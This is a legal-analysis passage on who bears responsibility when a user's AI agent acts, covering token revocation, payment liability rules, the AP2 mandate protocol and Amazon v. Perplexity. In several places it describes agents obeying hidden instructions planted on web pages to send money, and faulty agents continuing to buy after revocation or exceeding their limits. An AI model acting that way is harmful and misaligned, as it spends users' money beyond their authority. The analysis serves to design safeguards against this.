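Suppose the provider's terms of service say that Maya "irrevocably authorizes" it to use her airline account. The phrase gives the provider no immunity by itself. Earning a commission on every ticket would not give it one either, since D&D earned a commission on every case of wine and its authority was still revocable. At most, Maya would owe damages for revoking, and consumer law might rule those out.

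A provider that lends her money is in a stronger position. Suppose it lends her $380 for a refundable ticket, and she agrees that it may cancel the ticket through her account and take what she owes from the refund. This power secures a debt, so she probably can't revoke it, which in Hohfeld's terms means that she has a disability and the provider has an immunity. But the power covers only this cancellation and refund, so it doesn't let the provider buy her another flight, and it ends when she repays the $380.

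It may matter whether the provider lent Maya the fare or paid it on her behalf. Section 3.12 requires the secured duty to be separate from the duties a principal owes an agent as part of the agency, which include reimbursing the agent's expenses. So a provider that paid the airline as Maya's agent and wants its money back doesn't seem to qualify. The English rule looks more generous, since it can protect commission the agent has already earned. American providers would have a reason to call the payment a loan, though they might then have to comply with consumer credit rules.

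Maya might still be able to disconnect the provider from her account, even if she can't revoke its power. Doing so would break her agreement, and the provider would still have the legal power to cancel the ticket, but not the technical ability.

### Switching off a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel a token. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server that issued it. The server checks that the token belongs to this software and then invalidates it. If the server is temporarily unavailable, the software must treat the token as still working.

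In agency law, this would be renunciation, since the agent's own software sends the request. The procedure is useful when Maya uninstalls an app, but she can't rely on it to stop an agent that has malfunctioned or is following hidden instructions from a web page. For that she needs a control that the agent doesn't operate, such as a settings page on the authorization server's site. The standard mentions that users may revoke access directly, but doesn't define how.

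An agent attaches an access token to each order. It may also have a refresh token, which usually lasts longer and lets it get new access tokens without asking Maya again. The standard requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but the one it already has works until it expires.

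How soon a canceled token stops working also depends on how the airline checks it. The airline's server can verify a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the server will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires unless somebody has built a separate way to send it revocation notices. Other tokens only refer to a record that the issuer keeps, which the airline has to look up each time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized a query that lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active. The issuer can also use access tokens that expire within minutes, so that the agent has to keep requesting new ones and the issuer can refuse. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice to each service's risk assessment, because faster revocation requires more communication and more stored records.

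Sub-agents make revocation even harder. When an agent cancels a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it can. But if Maya's assistant has obtained a token for its sub-agent from another company's server, the standard doesn't require that server to cancel it. Human agents have a similar problem. An agent's knowledge generally counts as the principal's, but Kleinberger notes that the principal's knowledge doesn't count as the agent's. If Maya tells Ben to stop, Carla doesn't automatically have notice, and she may keep looking for flights until somebody tells her.

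### Checking authority when the agent acts

Human agents tend to stop when they learn that they have lost their authority, but an AI agent may continue for as long as its credentials work. Bucci, Caballero and Karp address this problem in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group for digital identity standards. They compare it to a well-known type of software bug, in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. They argue that services should check an agent's authority when it acts, as well as when issuing its credential, and should refuse the action by default if they can't confirm that the agent still has authority.

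Checking for revocation doesn't catch every case in which an agent should stop. Suppose that Maya buys her flight by phone and forgets to tell the agent. Because nobody has revoked the token, the issuer will confirm that it is active, and the agent may buy a second ticket. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". If Ben heard about the phone call, he would lose his actual authority because circumstances had changed, but the token doesn't record whether Maya still needs a flight. Renewing the token doesn't show that she does, either. Bucci and colleagues want systems to keep a record of the task separately from the credential, so that the task can end before the credential does.

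Bucci and colleagues also want systems to consider whether the user can still make decisions. Their model has five states, from normal to permanently incapacitated, which software would infer from signs such as whether the user responds and behaves as usual. If Maya seemed impaired, the agent would do only what she had approved in advance for that situation and would hold back her new instructions. This could protect someone with dementia from a scammer. It also goes well beyond the Restatement, under which Ben keeps his authority until he has notice that Maya's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found she lacks capacity. If the software mistook tiredness or a vacation for impairment, Maya would lose the power to direct her own agent. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who should make this judgment. At a minimum, the agent should obey an instruction to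 stop even when it holds back her other instructions, since stopping an ordinary purchase rarely does much harm.

Checking every action adds network traffic and reveals more of Maya's activity to the issuer. If the issuer's server goes down, her agent can't buy anything, which is annoying when she needs a flight and could be dangerous in a hospital. Bucci and colleagues accept exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems, as long as the designers justify them. Asking Maya to confirm everything would be worse, because people who get too many requests tend to grant broad permission just to stop them. Bucci and colleagues recommend matching the check to the consequences of the action. Even then, an order and a revocation can cross on the network, so no system can completely close the gap between a revocation and its effect.

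### The 10:07 purchase

Suppose a login company separate from the airline gives Maya's agent a self-contained token at 9:50, valid for 30 minutes. At 10:00 she tells the agent's provider to stop the agent and the login company to cancel the token. Because of a fault, the agent buys a $380 ticket at 10:07 anyway. The airline's server doesn't check tokens with the issuer. The airline has also filled earlier orders from this agent that Maya paid for.

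| Time | Permission from Maya | Technical ability | Legal power, if she also told the airline at 10:00 | Legal power, if the airline heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50, the agent gets the token | Yes | Yes | Yes, through actual authority | Yes, through actual authority |
| 10:00, Maya revokes | No | Yes | No | Yes, through apparent authority |
| 10:07, the agent buys | No | Yes | No, so she doesn't owe the fare | Yes, so she probably owes $380 |
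| 10:20, the token expires | No | No | No | Possibly, if the agent could order in some other way |

If Maya told the airline, it can't hold her to the purchase just because its server accepted the token. She should use a channel the airline provides for such notice. As Kleinberger explains, notice to an employee with authority to receive it counts as notice to the company, even if the employee tells nobody else. An email to the airline's press office might not count, and notice to her bank is a separate matter. If the airline had issued the token itself, canceling it on the airline's own site would presumably be notice, and the airline would have little basis for objecting that the cancellation hadn't passed from one of its servers to another.

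If the airline had not been told that Maya had withdrawn permission, she probably has to pay. Her complaint is then against the provider, which knew of the withdrawal at 10:00.

The gap matters more if the agent keeps buying. At 12 orders an hour, the number it can place after she revokes is 12 multiplied by the remaining life of the token in hours:

- **30-minute token issued at 9:50:** it expires at 10:20, which leaves 20 minutes. 12 × 20/60 = 4 orders, for example at 10:02, 10:07, 10:12 and 10:17. At $380 each, they cost $1,520.
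- **5-minute token issued at 9:58:** it expires at 10:03, which leaves 3 minutes. 12 × 3/60 = 0.6, so the agent can place one order at most. The order at 10:02 goes through, and the one at 10:07 fails.

The second result assumes that the login company refuses to renew the token after 10:00. If Maya had told only the agent to stop, and the faulty agent still had a working refresh token, it could get a new access token every five minutes and keep buying.

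Maya wouldn't necessarily owe the airline for all four tickets, even if it had heard nothing. A court would consider each order separately. The airline might reasonably believe that she wanted the first ticket, but a fourth ticket for the same passenger on the same morning should make it ask whether she wanted that one too.

An agent that works continuously needs 12 five-minute tokens an hour, compared with two 30-minute ones. If the airline instead checked every order with the issuer, it would also send 12 queries an hour, but the gap would shrink to the moment between the check and the sale. For purchases, checking each order therefore works better than using five-minute tokens and needs no more contact with the issuer. Checking searches too would take far more queries, because an agent might run hundreds before buying anything. The airline could reasonably skip those checks, since Maya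 loses very little if her agent looks up a fare at 10:07.

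## Purchases, payment mandates and who bears an unwanted charge

When Maya's AI agent buys a ticket with her debit card, the purchase involves two legal powers. One is the power to make a contract, which gives the seller a claim to the fare. The other is the power to order a payment, which lets Maya's bank take the fare out of her account. The distinction matters because agency and contract law govern the contract, while separate payment rules, which don't use Hohfeld's terms, govern the payment.

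Suppose that Maya asks her agent to book a flight through a travel agency for at most $400, and the agent mistakenly books one for $900. The agency never saw her limit. There are four possible results:

| Does the contract bind Maya? | Does the payment bind her? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She owed the agency $900 and has paid it. |
| Yes | No | The bank must put the money back, but she still owes the agency $900. |
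| No | Yes | The bank can leave the charge on her account. She has to get her money back from the agency. |
| No | No | The bank must put the money back, and she owes the agency nothing. |

### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which requires the bank to prove that the customer authorized a transfer. If the bank can't, the customer loses at most $50 when she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and at most $500 when she reports it within 60 days, with no cap after that, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

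The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with official comments. Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. So far, this favors Maya, because her agent had no actual authority to spend $900 and apparent authority isn't enough to make the transfer authorized.

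But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of access to the account. The official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is then "fully liable", unless she has notified the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized.

In Hohfeld's terms, Maya normally has an immunity against charges for transfers she didn't authorize. When she hands over her card, she gives up that immunity for every transfer the recipient makes with it. She can get it back by notifying the bank, but the exception refers only to notice that the person's transfers are no longer authorized at all, not to notice of a limit. A seller who learns of the $400 limit can no longer rely on apparent authority to charge her more, but a bank that learns of it may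 still be able to charge her the full $900.

Under Regulation E, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorized in the first place. If Maya takes the $900 flight, she can't use the regulation to get the fare back. The Consumer Bankers Association is therefore misleading when it writes that the exception doesn't apply if the consumer benefited from the transfer.

### Is software a "person"?

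Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization. Software is neither, so Maya might argue that the exception doesn't apply because she gave her card to a program. But the same definition applies to the rest of the rule, under which a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the program isn't a person and nobody else was involved, the obvious conclusion is that Maya initiated the transfer herself, using a tool.

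The bank could also argue that the provider is the person. If the provider stores Maya's card details on its servers, she has furnished them to an organization, and the exception fits easily. If she runs the agent on her own laptop and no company receives the details, the agent looks more like her tool. Either way, she probably bears the loss from an honest mistake.

The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question of who bears an unwanted charge as open, while the law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled between users and their banks. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions unless the bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedures. Goodwin seems right about ordinary mistakes, since every plausible reading of "person" leads to the same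 result.

The outcome is less clear if an outsider takes control of the agent. Suppose hidden text on a web page gets Maya's agent to send $900 to a stranger. The stranger is a person, has no authority, and never received the card from her. Under another official comment, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. That only partly helps Maya, because this stranger never got the device. The bank could reply that the agent initiated the transfer and she gave the agent her card.

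Safer credentials might also improve Maya's position. An access device is something that "may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. If her bank issued a credential that worked only with the agent's own secret key, she couldn't use it herself, so she could argue that she had never furnished an access device. This argument rests only on the wording, but a bank that designs such a credential should probably expect it.

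### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 and, like Regulation E, puts the burden of proof on the card issuer. But a charge counts as authorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this rule arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear at best whether the rule does. The official commentary on Regulation Z supports Goodwin's reading, because its own comment on family members and co-workers who exceed their authority also makes the cardholder pay.

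A benefit to the cardholder can defeat a claim under Regulation Z too. In a Connecticut case that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use, even if a different person had made the charges. If a provider pays Maya cashback for linking her card, the issuer might cite this case against her.

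A credit card gives Maya another way to challenge the charge. She can dispute a purchase if she didn't accept the goods or services, or if the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. If she wins, the seller bears the loss in practice. Goodwin worries that people who merely dislike what their agent chose will describe it as a delivery problem, and that sellers who lose too many disputes could face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Maya's complaint fits this rule poorly, since the agency is ready to deliver the flight her agent booked. She would do better to argue that she never agreed to buy it.

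The card networks have also promised that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized transactions on either debit or credit cards. This goes further than federal law, but it helps Maya only if the network treats her agent's mistake as unauthorized. Visa now requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Goodwin thinks following such rules will probably protect those companies from network fines, but it doesn't prevent their customers from suing them.

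### Wire transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, generally governs wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorized it. This is an unusual case in which technical ability comes close to creating a legal power, because whoever can pass the check can usually commit the customer's money.

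Section 4A-203 has an exception for a customer who can prove that the order came neither from someone she had entrusted with her payments nor from someone who got in through her systems or information she controlled. The exception protects a company if criminals learned its codes from the bank, but not Maya, who gave her agent the codes herself.

Her limit can matter here, however, because section 4A-202 also requires the bank to follow a customer's written instructions restricting which orders it accepts, if it has a reasonable opportunity to act on them and they don't conflict with their written agreement. If Maya has told the bank in writing to refuse wires above $400, a $900 wire shouldn't bind her. In this respect, Article 4A gives her more control than Regulation E does, even though Regulation E is meant to protect consumers and Article 4A mostly serves businesses.

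### One $900 charge, three payment methods

Suppose the travel agency takes all three forms of payment and nobody has committed fraud. Maya gave her payment details to the agent's provider. She reports the $900 booking the same day and doesn't use the ticket, but the agency refuses a refund.

| Payment method | Who bears the $900? | Why? | What would have changed this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Maya | She furnished the access device, so she is fully liable for transfers beyond the authority she gave. | Earlier notice to the bank that the provider's transfers were no longer authorized. She would then lose at most $50. |
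| Credit card | Probably Maya, or the agency if she wins a dispute | The agent probably had apparent authority, and the agency is ready to deliver what it sold. | Proof that the agency knew of the $400 limit. She would then have a good argument that she had never agreed to the purchase. |
| Wire | Maya | The order passed the security procedure, and came from an agent to which she had given access. | A written instruction to the bank to refuse wires above $400. |

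If the contract doesn't bind Maya, she can claim the $900 back from the agency however the agent paid. This is easiest with a credit card, because cardholders can often raise such a defense with the issuer before they pay the bill. After a wire, the agency already has the money, and she may have to sue for it.

She may also have a claim against the provider, which payment rules don't settle. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In one of the firm's examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that they never authorized an unusable ticket, although nobody had mentioned connections.

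The agent's choice of payment method therefore matters to Maya, even if the price is the same. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices will use new payment systems, such as ones based on stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar), which may not offer the same protection as cards. If the agency offered $10 off for paying this way, an agent told only to find the cheapest flight might accept.

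### The same charge in Britain

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized debit-card payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 of the loss. She bears all of it if she acted fraudulently, or if she intentionally or with gross negligence failed to protect her security details. The bank's record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she consented.

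The regulations have no equivalent to the American rule on furnished access devices, so a British bank would find it harder to make Maya pay for a £900 ticket. It might succeed by arguing that she consented because the agent used the agreed procedure, or that giving software her security details was grossly negligent.

British customers can also get a refund of some payments they *did* authorize. This applies to payments made through the seller, as card payments usually are, if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask. Whether Maya qualifies depends on what counts as her authorization. Her instruction to the agent contained no exact amount, and £900 is far above her £400 limit, but the agent's click at the checkout accepted an amount shown on the screen. The rule was probably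 meant for hotel and car-rental bills, where the customer agrees first and learns the total later. Maya also learned the total after giving her instruction, but the seller had stated the price before the agent accepted it.

### What banks and regulators have done

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, based its paper on a two-day meeting in fall 2025 with banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer advocates. Participants' proposals included licensing AI providers, banning secret payments from sellers to the companies behind agents, and creating a body to certify agents. Only a small minority wanted new legislation. The association thinks the law may not need to change immediately, and suggests that the industry consider private rules like those of the card networks. Banks have an interest in this position, since existing law makes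 the customer pay for many of an agent's mistakes. The association acknowledges this, and calls the access-device exception a "trap" for consumers.

When the paper came out in January 2026, federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal banking agencies left such agents out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a new framework for examining banks on AI, but it mainly tests whether their existing controls are adequate, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026). No US regulator seems to have decided whether a customer who gives an AI agent her card details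 has furnished an access device.

In November, Citi changed its online terms so that anything an outside company's AI agent does with a customer's account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, 송 reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

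A bank's terms can't take away Regulation E's protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights by contract. In Hohfeld's terms, the bank has a disability. For an honest mistake on a debit card, Citi's new term probably makes little difference, since Maya would have to pay anyway. If a hacker takes over her agent, the term matters more but is more likely to be invalid. Regulators are looking at whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

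Even a bank that wanted to refund every purchase beyond the customer's instructions would have trouble identifying those purchases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and payment companies a record of what the shopper authorized. Each record is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The version described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has five roles:

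- The **shopping agent** finds the flight and puts together the order.
- The **merchant** sells it. In Maya's case this is the travel agency.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the card details or other means of payment.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen that shows Maya what she is approving and obtains her signature. It must run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that it can't misread her or make something up.

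There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and is for the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and is for the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent hasn't chosen yet, such as "a return flight to Portland, at most $400". A closed mandate authorizes one particular order.

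If Maya wants the agent to buy without asking her again, the process works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The trusted surface shows them to Maya, and she signs them. They contain the agent's public key, which ties them to this agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent chooses a flight. The agency sends back the final order, C, with its own signature.
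3. The agent prepares a closed version of each mandate and signs both with its private key. Each closed mandate is tied to the order by a hash, h = H(C), a short code that changes if anybody alters the order.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and Maya's payment limits. If everything matches, it returns a payment credential for this purchase.
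5. The agent sends that credential and the checkout mandates to the agency. The agency checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets Maya's conditions. Its processor checks that the credential is for this order, and takes the payment.
6. The agency and the processor issue signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

If Maya is present, she doesn't need open mandates. She sees the final order on the trusted surface and signs the closed mandates herself.

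With a $400 limit in the open payment mandate, the credential provider would have to refuse the $900 booking in step 4. The agent would never get a payment credential, so nobody would have to apply Regulation E. This is the protocol's main benefit for Maya, and it depends on technical ability rather than anyone's legal position.

The protection has some gaps. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, to stop it from using one mandate for several orders. But the agent itself must follow this rule, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A faulty agent could ignore the rule and buy two $390 tickets, unless the credential provider kept its own record and refused the second payment. AP2 also needs a separate definition and test for each new kind of limit, such as a minimum time to change planes.

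AP2 also allows one company to play several of the five roles, or all of them. Maya's provider could therefore run both the agent and the screen that is supposed to protect her from the agent's mistakes. The signature on a mandate doesn't have to be Maya's either. Verifiers can accept one from a provider on a list of providers they trust, but such a mandate proves only that the provider vouched for her consent.

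### Mandates as evidence

If Maya disputes the charge, someone can collect the two mandates and their receipts, recompute the hash of the order, and repeat the checks from the original purchase. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what she and the companies involved saw. AP2 doesn't determine who wins the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records.

The bank may also have only half of the mandates. The credential provider, the network and the processor can supply the payment mandate, but only the agency or the shopping agent can supply the checkout mandate, and the protocol doesn't yet have an automatic way to request it. A bank that sees only the payment mandate could confirm that $390 was within Maya's limit but might not know that the ticket was to the wrong Portland.

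Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a credential format for this evidence. Each credential links a user to a cryptographic key, records the limits on the agent, and shows each company only the parts it needs. For example, the agency could check the destination while the bank checks the amount. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't require it. Google and Mastercard have contributed the two projects to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys. The alliance's payments working group is developing standards for purchases by AI agents.

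Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how people express and share their authorization, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two overlap because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Kaushik also expects Verifiable Intent to provide consistent evidence of what the user "actually approved". That is true if "approved" means "signed", because Verifiable Intent records what the user signed, even if she misread a limit in it.

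### What a mandate can change

In Hohfeld's terms, a mandate can be both an operative fact and an evidential one. Maya's signature can give the agent permission and actual authority, and the signed document later helps prove that she gave them. But the document can't prove that she understood it, that she had the legal capacity to make the contract, or that nobody else was using her phone.

What the mandate does to the other legal positions depends on the relationship:

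- **Maya and the agency.** If the agency has received the mandate, its $400 limit gives her an immunity against the $900 contract that a private instruction wouldn't.
- **Maya and the provider.** The mandate is good evidence that the agent broke her instructions, but it doesn't by itself give her a claim against the provider.
- **Maya and her bank.** The effect depends on the payment method. For a wire, the bank and Maya could agree to use mandates as the security procedure. An order with a valid mandate would then generally bind her, and the limit might count as a written instruction that the bank has to follow. For a debit card, she may be fully liable under Regulation E even if the bank received the limit and failed to check it.

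The last result is hard to defend, because the bank has the customer's signed limit and could have refused the payment automatically. The access-device exception makes more sense when a customer lends her card to a cousin, since the bank has no way to know what she told the cousin. The CFPB could fix this by revising its comment so that a limit the bank has received counts as notice that larger transfers aren't authorized. The bank would then bear the loss if it ignored Maya's limit, and Maya would bear it if the payment fell within a limit she had approved by mistake.

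## Account access and the platform's power to refuse

Maya can log in to her airline account, look up fares and buy a ticket. She wants her AI agent to do this for her, in the same account, but the airline objects to AI agents. May she use one anyway?

In Hohfeld's terms, she could have any of four positions toward the airline, though people tend to argue about whether she has a "right" to use an agent.

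| Position | What it would mean | What the airline could still do if she had only this |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Maya has no duty to the airline to keep her agent out of the account. | Block the agent |
| Claim | The airline has a duty to Maya not to block the agent. | End the duty by changing its terms, if it comes from them |
| Power | By authorizing the agent, Maya can make its use of the account lawful as against the airline. | Withdraw that permission the next day |
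| Immunity | The airline can't withdraw the permission that Maya gave. | Try to keep the agent out by technical means |

The power is easy to confuse with Maya's ability to give permission on her own behalf, which she always has. But the agent's provider may also owe the airline a duty to stay out of its computers, and Maya can release the provider from that duty only if the law gives her the power to do so.

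### Lord Lindley's mistake

In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), union officials wanted an Irish butcher named Leathem to dismiss workers who weren't in the union. They threatened one of his regular customers with a strike unless the customer stopped buying Leathem's meat. The House of Lords decided for Leathem. Lord Lindley reasoned that Leathem was at liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, that this liberty was a right, and that others therefore had a general duty not to prevent him from using it.

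Hohfeld accepted that Leathem had the liberty, which he called a privilege. But as with the shrimp salad, a privilege doesn't include a claim against interference, and Lindley had given no separate reason to think Leathem had one. Hohfeld didn't argue that Leathem should have lost. A court could decide that unions shouldn't put this kind of pressure on a man's customers, but it would have to defend that decision as a policy.

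It is the same mistake to argue that Maya is free to use an AI agent and that the airline therefore mustn't block it. Even Lindley's reasoning wouldn't help her much, because he was writing about people who wanted to deal with Leathem, and the airline is more like a customer who has decided not to buy from him. Lindley's argument would fit better if the airline welcomed her agent and the maker of her phone blocked it.

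It is also a mistake to infer that the airline's privilege of blocking an agent gives it a claim that the agent stay out. To get a court to keep the agent out, the airline needs a claim from another source, such as a contract or a statute. Amazon tried to base such a claim on a law against hacking.

### Amazon's objections to Comet

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products couldn't use the Amazon Store. The Assistant used it anyway, through the accounts of customers who had asked it to. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access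 to marketplace*.

The main practical dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon wanted Comet to use this string to reveal when the Assistant was at work. Perplexity declined because Amazon could then have blocked the Assistant.

Amazon (2025) objected in an October 31 letter to Perplexity that Comet made shopping worse because it didn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that Perplexity was interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks by hiding the Assistant. Perplexity replied that credentials stayed on the user's own device and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements (Insurance Journal,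 2025). Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents.

The complaint about deliveries is weak. If Maya would rather save ten minutes than combine two parcels, that seems to be her business. Amazon's complaint about identification is stronger. A platform that can't distinguish an agent from a customer can't watch for agent errors, such as obeying hidden text on a product page, or ask what the agent's limits are. But Perplexity had little reason to identify the Assistant if Amazon would only block it. Amazon would have had a better case if it had offered to admit agents that identified themselves and met reasonable security requirements.

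### Power Ventures and the March injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity AI in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint's comparison of Perplexity's code to a lockpick. Under the CFAA provision it used, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

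Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks in one place. Its users let it use their Facebook accounts, and it sent promotional messages through them. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough. As Mondaq summarizes the rule, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users shared their credentials voluntarily, and access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized.

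In Hohfeld's terms, Facebook had a power to end Power Ventures' permission, and neither Power Ventures nor the users had an immunity against it. The court gave the example of a woman who lets a friend fetch jewelry from her safe deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out and ban him, whatever she says. The example is persuasive because the friend is armed. It would be less persuasive if the bank had banned him because it wanted customers to come in person and see its mortgage offers, but the rule in *Power Ventures* doesn't require a platform to have a good reason.

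On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on this precedent and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought the question was close, but found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorized Perplexity's access, even though the customers had. About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended this preliminary injunction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

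The trade group Airlines for America and the National Retail Federation filed briefs in the appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed one for Perplexity with the American Civil Liberties Union. The institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Journalists also use software to collect information from websites whose owners might prefer they didn't.

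### Who "accesses" Amazon?

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion turned on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
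5. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore exchange messages only with the user's computer, never directly with Amazon's. Following an earlier Supreme Court case, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and decided that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's. The Assistant couldn't have accessed it either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

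According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the *Power Ventures* court had also assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on authorization.

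Another reason the court read the statute narrowly is that the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favor of the defendant, even in civil cases. If Perplexity's access violated the CFAA, its users might also have committed a crime by helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity does much more than supply a tool. A customer might type only "get me some AA batteries", and Perplexity's servers then choose every click. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill, but autofill doesn't choose what to buy. The court's answer works fairly well for the CFAA if access means entry, since someone who gives directions over the phone hasn't entered the building.

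It works less well for the California statute, which also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed. The court held that this person was still the user. But more than one person can cause the same access, and a company whose servers select each step could plausibly be one of them. The court might have done better to accept that the company caused the access and then ask whether the customer's permission was enough.

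ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity acted without authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. In Hohfeld's terms, the ruling therefore doesn't give customers a power to authorize Perplexity, or an immunity against Amazon's objections. The court found only that Perplexity probably didn't access Amazon's computers, which is the act that would have required authorization. *Power Ventures* is still good law, so a platform can still end a company's permission to access its computers, though this matters little to a company that doesn't access them.

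### What Amazon can still do

The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims on the evidence so far. It stressed that it wasn't creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself access a website. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use.

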